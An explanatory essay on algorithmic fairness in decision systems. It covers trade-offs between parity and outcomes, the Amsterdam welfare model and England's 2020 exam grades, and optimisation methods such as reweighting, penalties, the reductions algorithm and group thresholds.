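Sometimes one group gets less because its members cost more to help. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) considers how the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, might pay for clients' rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to an arrest warrant and weeks in jail. One obvious plan is to fund the rides that raise attendance most per dollar, but the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse than its white residents, so their rides cost more. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records of 22,283 cases, and assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone given a ride attends. With a budget of about $80,000, the public defender following this plan would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

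They propose an objective that starts by giving each client's result a value, such as

(a + c₁y)(1 + c₂f),

where *a* is 1 if the client gets a ride, *y* is 1 if she attends court, and *f* is 1 if she often encounters the police, who could arrest her on a warrant. The policymaker chooses c₁ and c₂. If c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 1, giving a client a ride and having her attend is worth 4, or 8 if she often encounters the police. The objective then subtracts a penalty for unequal spending on different groups. In one set of simulations with an average budget of $5 per client, a mild penalty reduced the shortfall for Vietnamese clients from $3.36 to $2.21.

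The penalty applies to unequal spending and not to how people fare, so this objective combines consequences with a form of parity. But whoever sets the size of the penalty has to decide how many extra missed court dates to accept in return for more equal spending, a decision that a designer who simply demands parity can avoid.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans what trade-off they would choose in an imaginary place with equal numbers of black and white residents, where the black residents live farther from court. Most respondents would accept somewhat lower court attendance to provide more rides for black clients. Answers varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans, but the average answer in each party gave black clients about half the rides. The researchers conclude that fixed rules risk ignoring what the people concerned want. Yet statistical parity also requires giving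 black clients half the rides here, so a policymaker who followed the average answer would adopt it. Unlike the Mechanical Turk workers who compared equally accurate algorithms, these respondents chose after seeing how much parity would reduce attendance.

Such an objective can still leave out the best option. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging judges from issuing warrants when people miss court might be simpler and more effective.

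### Equality by making people worse off

A designer can close a gap between groups by treating the better-off group worse, even if nobody else benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary AI system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients. Suppose it catches 80 of every 100 cases among white patients and 60 among black patients. The hospital raises the figure for black patients to 70 by flagging more doubtful cases, and decides that going further would cause too many false alarms. It could still equalise the rates by flagging fewer doubtful cases among white patients, until the system caught only 70 of every 100 cases in that group too. The system would then miss ten more cancers for every 100 white patients with the disease, and no black patient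 would be better off.

Parity in the training programme is different because there are only 90 places. B can gain places only if A loses them, so each place moved benefits someone. A cancer prediction for one patient doesn't use up a prediction for another, though follow-up scans might be scarce.

Developers can level down without meaning to. They usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a parity metric, and the way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is often to change the predictions the model is least sure of, in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the toolkits Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and in the results they present, the software closed the gap partly by lowering the rate of the group that had been doing better. Anyone who saw only the size of the remaining gap would not notice this. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found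 that most fairness methods for image recognition equalised true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

Hu and Chen prove that tightening a parity requirement on a common type of classifier can leave both groups worse off. They used an approximation to parity that is easier to compute, which may account for part of the harm.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives a starker case against equal shares. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are 40 units. If everyone gets four, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Some egalitarians, such as G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, still hold that justice favours equality even when it benefits nobody, though they allow that other values may matter more. Someone who agrees with them can regret the gap in cancer detection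 and still refuse to close it by missing more cancers.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the hospital had to catch at least 75% of cancers in each group, it would have to accept more false alarms among black patients or find better data about them. It would have no reason to miss more cancers among white patients.

### Uncertain benefits and individual claims

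All these objectives require someone to estimate how decisions affect people. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) points out that people's benefits depend on private preferences, which a regulator may not know. A fairness constraint based on a wrong assumption about which group is disadvantaged can harm the group it was meant to protect. Delayed effects are even harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues assume that the effect of a loan is known, whereas *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that does not need a formula for the effect in advance. A designer who uses this method must still choose which later result to measure, such as how much borrowers save.

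Parity does not remove this uncertainty. If dropping out does serious harm, admitting more low-band applicants will hurt them whether or not anyone has measured the harm. But parity has the practical advantage that outsiders can check it by counting. A bank that wanted to refuse black applicants could claim that it was protecting them from default, and the applicants would find it hard to prove that the bank had exaggerated the risk.

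Another objection is that adding up benefits can ignore what each person is owed. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons, because it lets other people's gains make up for one person's loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is trapped under equipment and getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. With enough viewers, their total pleasure outweighs his pain, yet it seems wrong to leave him there. Giving extra weight to the worst off raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh his pain, but with any finite weight, some number would still be enough.

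People who lose places in the training programme can make a similar complaint. A poor applicant from A might ask why she should give up an 80% chance of finishing so that a richer applicant from B can have a 20% chance. Unlike a weight on group B, alpha fairness can take her poverty into account.

Hertweck and colleagues observe that theories of justice usually concern individuals, while most fairness metrics compare groups. They suggest first deciding what each person should ideally receive, then checking whether one group bears more of the shortfall. For example, if everyone who could finish the course should have a place, the programme's original rule wrongly denies one to a larger share of such people in B than in A. On this view, that difference is a reason to care about true positive rates.

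### Outcome bias

We can judge a rule by its consequences without judging each decision by how it turned out. If a lender approves someone who has an 80% chance of repaying, the decision is equally reasonable whether or not the borrower repays. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that outcomes nevertheless affect how people judge decisions. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants thought worse of the decision when the patient died than when he survived, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

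This bias could distort a fairness objective based on public reactions. Suppose a court releases 20 defendants who each have a 5% risk of committing a violent crime, and one of them does. People may then demand a stricter rule without considering the 19 others whom it would have kept in jail. To compare the two rules, the court needs to count the harms of both detention and crime across everyone it might release.

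Results are still evidence about whether the estimates were right. If 90 students each have an 80% chance of finishing, we would expect about 18 to drop out, and anything from 11 to 25 would be unsurprising. If 35 dropped out, the programme should doubt the 80% estimate. One student who drops out may have a valid complaint about the teaching, but her dropping out is very weak evidence about whether the programme was right to admit her.

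## When a fair process and a fair outcome conflict

An organisation can follow careful procedures and still treat one group worse than another. It can also reach a plausible spread of results by a method that people find unfair. Amsterdam consulted widely on a model for checking welfare applications and tested it for bias, but could not show that it was free of discrimination. England's exam regulator kept national grades fairly close to those of earlier years, but pupils rejected how it had graded them.

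### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first review. It was supposed to flag fewer people and be right about more of them. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age.

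The city also had to decide what counted as bias. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and the city's aggregate results, and compared several measures of bias for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
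| Share flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship on three of these measures, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch citizens. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Spreading this burden evenly across groups does not give blameless people in each group the same chance of avoiding it. The figures imply that about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 40 of every 100 others did not need investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 14 of every 100 people in each group, it would flag 26% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 35% of the blameless others. The measure also depends on investigators' opinions about who needed investigating, which the city admitted were subjective.

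When the city tested the first version in 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had needed investigating and more weight to those in which they had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap the city was measuring, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model worse for full-time parents compared with other applicants.

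In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications. Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, reports that it scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, 2025). This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. But according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

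The city may have been right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. If half of the 408 flags were wrong, and as many women as men applied, a 22% difference would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in seven. But the trial was also too small to show that the model was unbiased.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although the project had shown that they were biased too.

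In March 2022, about a year before the live trial began, the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, had called for the project to end. It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was using too much personal data to find the roughly 3% of applications that were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. The council's objections were mainly about process, and equal error rates would not have addressed them.

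The trial had procedural safeguards. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked each flag, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. Applicants could also opt out. None did, but that may not show approval, since someone who needs the money may worry that opting out would look suspicious. Çapkurt adds that it is unclear whether the city told people why the model had flagged them.

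The complaints about distribution concerned the differences by nationality, sex and parenthood, while others concerned consequences, such as the intrusion and delayed payments that blameless applicants could face. The project also cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague other ways the city could have spent the money, such as hiring people to contact residents in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

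### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. These included A levels, which pupils in England usually take at 18 and universities use for admissions. The government told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to award grades in a similar pattern to earlier years.

For each subject, teachers ranked their pupils and submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the regulator did not simply use the teachers' grades, because they would have raised the share of A-level grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, and because some schools had been more generous than others. Ofqual wanted a grade to represent the same standard at every school.

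Its model used a school's past results in a subject to predict how many of each grade the school should receive, adjusting for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in the order that teachers had ranked the pupils. Suppose a tenth of a school's chemistry pupils usually get an A or better, and this year's 20 pupils did about as well in earlier exams as past pupils had. The two highest-ranked pupils get As and the third gets a B, however good her work is.

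When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Yet the share of grades at A or above had risen since 2019, by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

This was partly because the same rule treated large and small classes differently. When only a few pupils have taken a subject, their results are a poor guide to how the next few will do, so for groups of fewer than 15 the model gave more weight to teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, acknowledged that this helped private schools. Ofqual could have kept the national totals down by grading large classes more harshly, but it decided not to penalise their pupils for generous grades elsewhere.

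Whether the model was unfair to poorer pupils depends on what one compares its grades with. At the House of Commons Education Committee's 2020 hearing, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, the chair, Robert Halfon, pointed out that the model had lowered the share of poorer pupils' grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points from their teachers' assessments, compared with 8.3 for better-off pupils. Ofqual replied that differences between groups in the final grades were close to those in earlier years. Both statements can be true if teachers had been more generous to poorer pupils. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later found that the teachers' grades did slightly narrow the gap between the most deprived areas and others. Ofqual had treated the gap in earlier years as normal, so a model that restored it would appear unbiased.

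Other complaints were about the process. In correspondence published by Schools Week (2021), a critic warned before the results that pupils would be "judged on their schools’ prior attainment and not on individual merit". Ofqual knew that the model could underrate strong pupils at schools with weak records, and planned to correct those cases through appeals. But a pupil could not appeal merely because she thought her teacher had misjudged her. Taylor told the committee that there was no sensible way to hear such an appeal without a standard piece of work to examine.

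Pupils could lose university places over a grade they had no chance to improve in time. The government had offered exams in the autumn, but Taylor said that by July these were no longer a reasonable alternative. Giving everyone higher grades could also put the next year's applicants at a disadvantage. On 17 August the government stopped treating the model's grades as final, and each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he received more complaints about this change than about the original A-level results.

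Taylor used an example to explain why pupils had found the system so hard to accept. In it, 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them do badly in the exam and get a B. If a model reproduces the usual results, 200 pupils still get a B, but none of them has sat an exam.

### Three positions on process and outcome

Proceduralists hold that a fair process makes its result fair. Robert Nozick defended a view of this kind about property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that if people acquired their goods justly and exchanged them freely, the resulting distribution is just, however unequal. A proceduralist could similarly say that pupils who sit the same exam under the same conditions have no grounds to complain about their grades. This view is attractive partly because it doesn't require people to agree on what the right distribution would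 be.

The proceduralist view is hardest to defend when there is a right answer for the process to find, as in Rawls's example of a criminal trial. If investigators follow every rule and still wrongly refuse a welfare applicant her benefits, she is owed the money. A proceduralist can say that the city treated her fairly and she was unlucky, but calling her unlucky also requires a standard for judging the result. A consistent process can also pass on earlier disadvantages. Ofqual's model used the same formula for most schools, but a pupil at a school with a poor record was competing for fewer As.

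Instrumentalists hold that a process matters only for the results it tends to produce. The philosopher Richard Arneson takes this view of political institutions, including democracy. For an instrumentalist, appeals are valuable because they correct mistakes and make officials more careful. On this view, Amsterdam should have used either the model or the caseworkers, whichever did less harm overall. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, made a related point when he said that stopping the project was itself a decision to return to a biased process.

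Instrumentalism cannot easily explain why it would matter how the 200 pupils in Taylor's example got their Bs. Suppose an exam board loses a pupil's paper and secretly gives her the B that a model predicts, which happens to be the grade she had earned. She is no worse off, but the board still seems to have wronged her. In the experiment with job seekers, participants valued an appeal about as much when a system made few errors as when it made many, which also suggests that people value more than results.

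The pupil with the lost paper never learns what happened, so an instrumentalist cannot point to her distress as a bad result of the unfair treatment. A better reply is that exam boards that invent grades will usually get some wrong, which is good reason to condemn the practice even when it does no harm. This may explain our reaction, but it implies that the pupil herself has no complaint, which many people will find hard to accept.

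Pluralists hold that process and results both matter and that neither can replace the other. This fits the Amsterdam case well, because the Participation Council could have objected to the lack of democratic control even if the model had shown no bias. Blameless people would still have had reason to object to an unequal risk of investigation if the council had approved the project.

However, pluralism does not determine how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose reviewing appeals would cost the training programme as much as five high-band places, which would be expected to produce four completions. An instrumentalist who cared only about completions would fund the reviews if they added more than four by finding applicants the test had misjudged. A pluralist might fund them if they added only three, or one, but pluralism doesn't set a minimum. A welfare-based objective could include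 a value for being heard, but someone would still have to choose that value.

One answer is to guarantee a few procedural rights, such as a reason for each decision and a review by someone who can change it, and then choose the system with the best results from those that guarantee these rights. The designer still has to decide how much worse the results can be in exchange for the rights. The other two positions avoid this difficulty only by denying that process and results can both matter in their own right, so the difficulty is not a reason to prefer them.

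### Narayanan's category error

A category error ascribes a property to something that cannot have it, such as a colour to a number. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, suggests that much of algorithmic fairness makes this mistake (*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, 2025). He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only weakly connected to what happens to people, and that whether a decision is fair therefore depends on the whole organisation that makes it.

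Narayanan gives an example from Kentucky, where the introduction of risk scores helped white defendants more than black defendants. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in more racially mixed urban areas, a difference that researchers could not have found by studying the scores alone.

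He also argues that comparing groups leaves out what an organisation owes to everyone. If COMPAS had shown no racial gap, people could still have asked whether a state may detain someone for a crime they have not committed. A hiring tool can treat groups equally because it is useless for all of them. Journalists who tested Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from video, found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. An audit for bias might not show that such scores have nothing to do with the job.

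Narayanan is particularly concerned with explanations, appeals and other ways to contest individual decisions. Several governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often relying on faulty data and giving them no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Narayanan observes that organisations have been quicker to fix statistical gaps than to offer meaningful appeals. One reason is that appeals require staff, and organisations often automate decisions to save on staff.

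Narayanan thinks a formula cannot settle how large a gap is acceptable. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. One can define fairness so that this gap is acceptable or unacceptable. He thinks democratic politics should decide how far Amazon should make up for a history of segregation.

The main reply is that metrics can expose harms that individual appeals miss. Suppose a model wrongly flags 22 of every 100 women and 18 of every 100 men. Any of the 22 women might win an appeal by showing that her application was correct, but her case would not reveal that the model wrongly flags women more often. Even someone who knew both rates could not identify the four women who would have avoided a flag at the men's rate. People whom Amsterdam's caseworkers had wrongly flagged could already complain,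 but the city discovered the caseworkers' bias by comparing groups.

Appeals also require a decision about a particular person. Amazon made no decisions about individual residents of the neighbourhoods it left out, so the gap came to light through comparing neighbourhoods. In the Dutch childcare scandal, parents needed both a way to clear their names and a count of accusations by background. Most of those accused were migrants or the children of migrants, a pattern that such a count could have shown but no single family could see.

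Narayanan can accept much of this, since he describes fairness metrics as "at best diagnostics" that may reveal discrimination in the wider system. His stronger claim, that the usual approach is a category error, applies to statistics about a model alone, but not in the same way to statistics about what a whole system does, such as how often Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly sent women to investigators. Those figures describe what happened to people, but collecting them does not give those people a hearing.

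## Writing fairness into an optimisation problem

Amsterdam tried to make its welfare model fairer by changing how much each past case counted in training. A developer can also change what the training maximises, or change how the system turns the model's scores into decisions. *Classification* compares the three approaches. Changing the data works with any model trained on it afterwards. Changing the training objective can give the most accurate decisions for a given level of fairness, but it requires access to the data and the training process. Changing the decisions, such as by setting a separate threshold for each group, works without access to the model's internals, but it openly treats people differently by group. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 44.8% of the GitHub projects it sampled changed the training and 37.9% changed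 the data.

### Reweighting the data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed reweighting more than a decade ago. It makes some past cases count for more than others, so that group and outcome look unrelated. A case from group *s* with outcome *c* gets the weight

w = P(s) × P(c) / P(s and c),

which is the share of such cases there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by their actual share.

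Suppose the training programme learns from 200 past applicants who match its table. Completers from A make up 28% of these records. If group and outcome were unrelated, they would make up 23.5%, because A is half of the records and 47% of all applicants complete. Each completer from A therefore gets a weight of 0.84 (23.5 / 28). Completers from B get 1.24, and non-completers get 1.20 in A and 0.85 in B. After weighting, each group has a base rate of 47%.

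A model trained on the weighted records and given each applicant's group would score the high band at 0.74 in A and 0.85 in B, and the low band at 0.15 in A and 0.27 in B. Everyone in the high band would still outrank everyone in the low band, so the programme would fill its 90 places as before, even though the weights had removed the gap from the training data.

When reweighting does change decisions, it can make them worse for one group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of several scenarios. In one scenario, a fifth of the people belonged to a minority, and 13.5% of the minority had some condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting halved the gap between the groups in how often the model predicted the condition. But the model then missed 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%,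 which is about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority.

The rates of missed cases became more equal, but about three quarters of that improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, a form of levelling down. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gaps would have thought the method had succeeded.

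This loss is greater for small groups because reweighting pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is close to the rate in the largest group. The simulated records were accurate, however. If doctors had missed many cases in a minority group, its recorded rate would be too low. Ionescu and colleagues point out that reweighting might then correct this error by raising the group's predicted risk.

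### Constraints and penalties

A developer who changes the training objective can state the acceptable gap directly. If the number of places stays at 90, moving *k* of them from high-band applicants in A to low-band applicants in B reduces expected completions from 72 to 72 − 0.6*k* and the gap in selection rates from 0.30 to 0.30 − 0.02*k*.

A constraint is a limit that the solution must satisfy. If B's selection rate must be at least four-fifths of A's, then 30 + *k* must be at least 0.8(60 − *k*), which requires *k* to be 10 or more. Each extra move reduces expected completions, so the optimal solution is *k* = 10, which leaves 66 expected completions.

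A penalty instead subtracts something from the objective for every bit of the gap that remains. The programme would then maximise

72 − 0.6k − λ(0.30 − 0.02k),

where λ is the weight on the gap. Each move costs 0.6 completions and saves 0.02λ in penalty. If λ is below 30, nothing moves. If it is above 30, all 15 places move, and the optimiser stops there only because further moves would open a gap in the other direction. At exactly 30, any number of moves from 0 to 15 is equally good. Raising λ from 29 to 31 would therefore cost nine completions at a stroke, and no value would reliably produce the four-fifths result.

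The jump occurs because every move involves the same loss. With finer scores, the first moves would involve small losses and later ones larger losses, so the optimiser could stop partway. Penalising the square of the gap also allows a compromise, because the penalty per point is larger for a wide gap than for a narrow one. In the training programme, a weight of 150 on the squared gap would lead the optimiser to move ten places.

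Choosing the weight λ is a moral judgement about how many completions a smaller gap is worth. Setting λ at 30 means that narrowing the gap by one percentage point is worth 0.3 of a completion, so someone who would reject that trade should not set λ that high. A developer can easily overlook this by treating λ as a technical setting and trying different values until the results look reasonable.

A constraint also implies a rate of exchange between completions and the gap, but that rate depends on the circumstances. Suppose the completion rates under a more accurate test were 90% and 10%, so that each move meant 0.8 fewer completions. The four-fifths constraint would still require ten moves and leave the same gap, but the moves would now lose eight completions instead of six. A penalty with λ at 35, which moves all 15 places under the original test, would move none under the more accurate one,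 because a penalty fixes the rate of exchange and lets the gap vary.

### The reductions algorithm

Many early methods for adding constraints worked with only one kind of model. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to add them to almost any kind. They start from the problem

minimise err(h) subject to Mμ(h) ≤ c.

Here err(*h*) is the share of people the classifier *h* misclassifies, and μ(*h*) is a list of averages, such as each group's selection rate. The matrix **M** turns these averages into gaps, and **c** lists the largest size allowed for each gap. For statistical parity, each gap is the difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate.

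The Lagrangian form of the problem replaces the limits with prices:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + λᵀ(Mμ(h) − c).

Now λ is a list containing a price for each constraint, and no price can be negative. This looks like a penalty, but the algorithm finds the prices instead of leaving the developer to choose them. Agarwal and colleagues treat the search as a game. One player chooses classifiers to make *L* small, and the other chooses prices to make it large. The game goes as follows:

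1. Put the same price on every constraint, with a cap on the total.
2. Turn the prices into costs for individual decisions. Every mistake costs 1. Admitting someone costs extra if their group's selection rate is too high, and less if it is too low.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to minimise the total cost.
4. Average all the classifiers so far, and all the prices so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by switching to something else.
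5. Otherwise, raise the prices of the constraints that the latest classifier violated, lower the others, and return to step 2.

Suppose the training programme had no limit on places and aimed to make as few mistakes as possible. Let δ be the extra penalty for admitting someone from A. Since the groups are the same size, δ is also the reduction in the penalty for admitting someone from B. Admitting a high-band applicant from A carries an average penalty of 0.2 + δ and refusing one carries 0.8, so the classifier admits them if δ is below 0.6. Admitting a low-band applicant from B carries an average penalty of 0.8 − δ and refusing one carries 0.2, so it admits them if δ is above 0.6.

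When the penalty is below 0.6, the classifier admits 60 people from A and 30 from B, and when it is above 0.6, the classifier admits nobody from A and all 100 from B. Neither result is close to parity. The algorithm collects both kinds of classifier as the penalty moves back and forth across 0.6, then uses one of them at random for each applicant. Using the first for 10 applicants in 13 and the second for the other 3 gives both groups a selection rate of 46%.

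Two applicants from the same group with identical records could therefore get different decisions. For developers who don't want this, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying many fixed penalties and keeping the single classifier with the best trade-off. In this example, developers could only choose between the two lopsided rules, but with finer scores there would usually be a rule in between.

The algorithm guarantees that the final classifier has an expected error close to the lowest that the constraints allow, and that it exceeds the limits by at most a small amount. This leeway depends on the amount of data about each group, and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A group with 100 examples would have about ten times the leeway of a group with 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities.

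*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods of this kind, warns that the difference between two groups can be up to twice the limit, which a developer might not expect. The limit applies to each group's distance from the overall selection rate, so if the programme's overall rate is 45% and the limit is five points, A can be at 50% and B at 40%.

Predictive parity and calibration don't fit this framework, because it requires groups that stay the same whatever the classifier does. Both criteria concern people who receive a particular decision or score, and the classifier determines who those people are.

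In tests on four datasets, including the COMPAS records, the algorithm generally matched or beat the older methods. Reweighting often left a substantial gap. Adjusting decisions after training removed the gap but sometimes caused more errors than necessary. Most methods reduced accuracy only slightly, although the tests measured accuracy against records that might themselves be biased.

### Group thresholds and hidden attributes

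Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that separate thresholds for each group are the most accurate way to meet a limit on the gap between the groups' selection rates, or on the ratio of those rates. Once the programme has decided how many people to take from each group, it gets the most expected completions by taking those most likely to finish, which a threshold within each group does. With 45 places for each group, this gives the 63 expected completions calculated earlier.

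Separate thresholds use group membership openly, so using them in the United States risks a claim of disparate treatment. Some developers therefore use the protected attribute during training but withhold it from the finished model. The model can then reach parity only by using other inputs that indicate group membership.

Lipton and colleagues use invented records of past hiring to demonstrate the problem. In these records, employers had hired people solely for their work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The records also included hair length, which had not affected hiring, but women tended to have longer hair. A model that had to equalise men's and women's hiring rates without access to applicants' sex did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted long-haired men with less.

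The same thing could happen in the training programme. Suppose 70% of A and 30% of B list a hobby that has nothing to do with finishing the course. If the programme must admit 45 people from each group using only the band and the hobby, its best rule is to refuse some high-band applicants who have the hobby and admit some low-band applicants who don't. The programme would then need about 24 swaps instead of 15, and could expect under 58 completions instead of 63. About four high-band applicants from B would lose their places because they have a hobby more common in A, and about five low-band applicants from A would get in because they don't have it.

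Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in about 9,000 real applications for a master's degree in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the successful women as rejected. The constrained model then turned down 43 people whom an ordinary model would have admitted. Five of them were women whose records resembled those of male applicants. The constrained method could not raise the ratio of women's selection rate to men's above 0.78, whereas separate thresholds for men and women raised it to almost 1 while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

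Inputs that look more relevant than hair length can cause the same problem. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a model might reach parity by favouring applicants in human-computer interaction, a field more women have chosen, over those in machine learning. A woman who wanted a place would then have a reason to avoid machine learning, which would reinforce the imbalance the constraint was meant to correct.

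### Parity on each trait but not on combinations

An optimiser has no reason to equalise anything the constraint leaves out. Suppose half of each group in the training programme are women, and the developer requires equal selection rates by group and by sex. This allocation satisfies both constraints exactly:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted from A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
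| Admitted from B | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Total | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

Women in A and men in B have a 10% chance of a place, and everyone else has an 80% chance. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) reports that ordinary machine learning methods can produce similar violations on real data without anyone intending them.

One remedy is to add a constraint for every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and eighteen yes-or-no attributes already give 262,144. Kearns and colleagues proved that even checking a finished classifier for unfairness to some subgroup can be computationally intractable in the worst case. However, this check is equivalent to a standard learning problem, and common learning methods often solve such problems well enough in practice.

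Their own training method is also a game, in which an auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation and a learner adjusts the classifier in response. The developer still has to choose the protected attributes that define the subgroups. On crime data with 18 such attributes, the method produced classifiers that had approximately equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups and still predicted better than a trivial rule.

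Most developers use simpler methods. Popoola and Sheppard cite later research in which common techniques such as reweighting and post-processing often met the limits for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

### Optimising the process or the outcome

A developer could also optimise for a measure of procedural fairness. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this with optimising for statistical parity. They matched each person in the training data with the most similar person in the other group, and penalised the model for any difference in how much each input contributed to the two predictions. They evaluated the results with GPF_FAE, the metric that tests whether similar people in different groups receive decisions for similar reasons.

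On average across seven datasets, the penalty raised the GPF_FAE score from 0.16 to 0.92, where 1 is best, and lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 83.5%. The gap in selection rates also fell, from 19 percentage points to 12. An ordinary model often favours the better-off group more than the other inputs would justify, and removing that preference makes the rates more equal. But on the COMPAS data, the gap grew from 24 to 26 points.

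Wang and colleagues then optimised for parity instead, using a penalty, the reductions algorithm and a method that trains a second model to detect group membership. The gap in selection rates shrank, but GPF_FAE scores fell on the two datasets where they had been higher and stayed near zero on the others. The models had reached parity by counting membership of the disadvantaged group in a person's favour.

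These aims conflict in the training programme. Because more people in A are in the high band, a rule that treats everyone in the same band alike can equalise the groups' selection rates only if it ignores the bands.

The results have some limitations. The models could see the protected attribute, so they could easily offset one preference with another. The researchers had also enlarged the gap in three of the datasets by resampling them. They used the same weight of 0.5 for the procedural penalty on every dataset, so the results show the trade-off at that weight rather than the best one available.

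Wang and colleagues recommend removing bias from the data first, then training a model that treats similar people similarly. In their experiments this produced small gaps and high GPF_FAE scores. But changing the data can move the conflict there instead of resolving it. If the change makes a strong applicant from A look weaker, a model that treats equal records equally will still treat that applicant worse than an equally strong applicant from B. The change is justified if the original record overstated the applicant's ability, but the model's procedural fairness score can't show whether it did.

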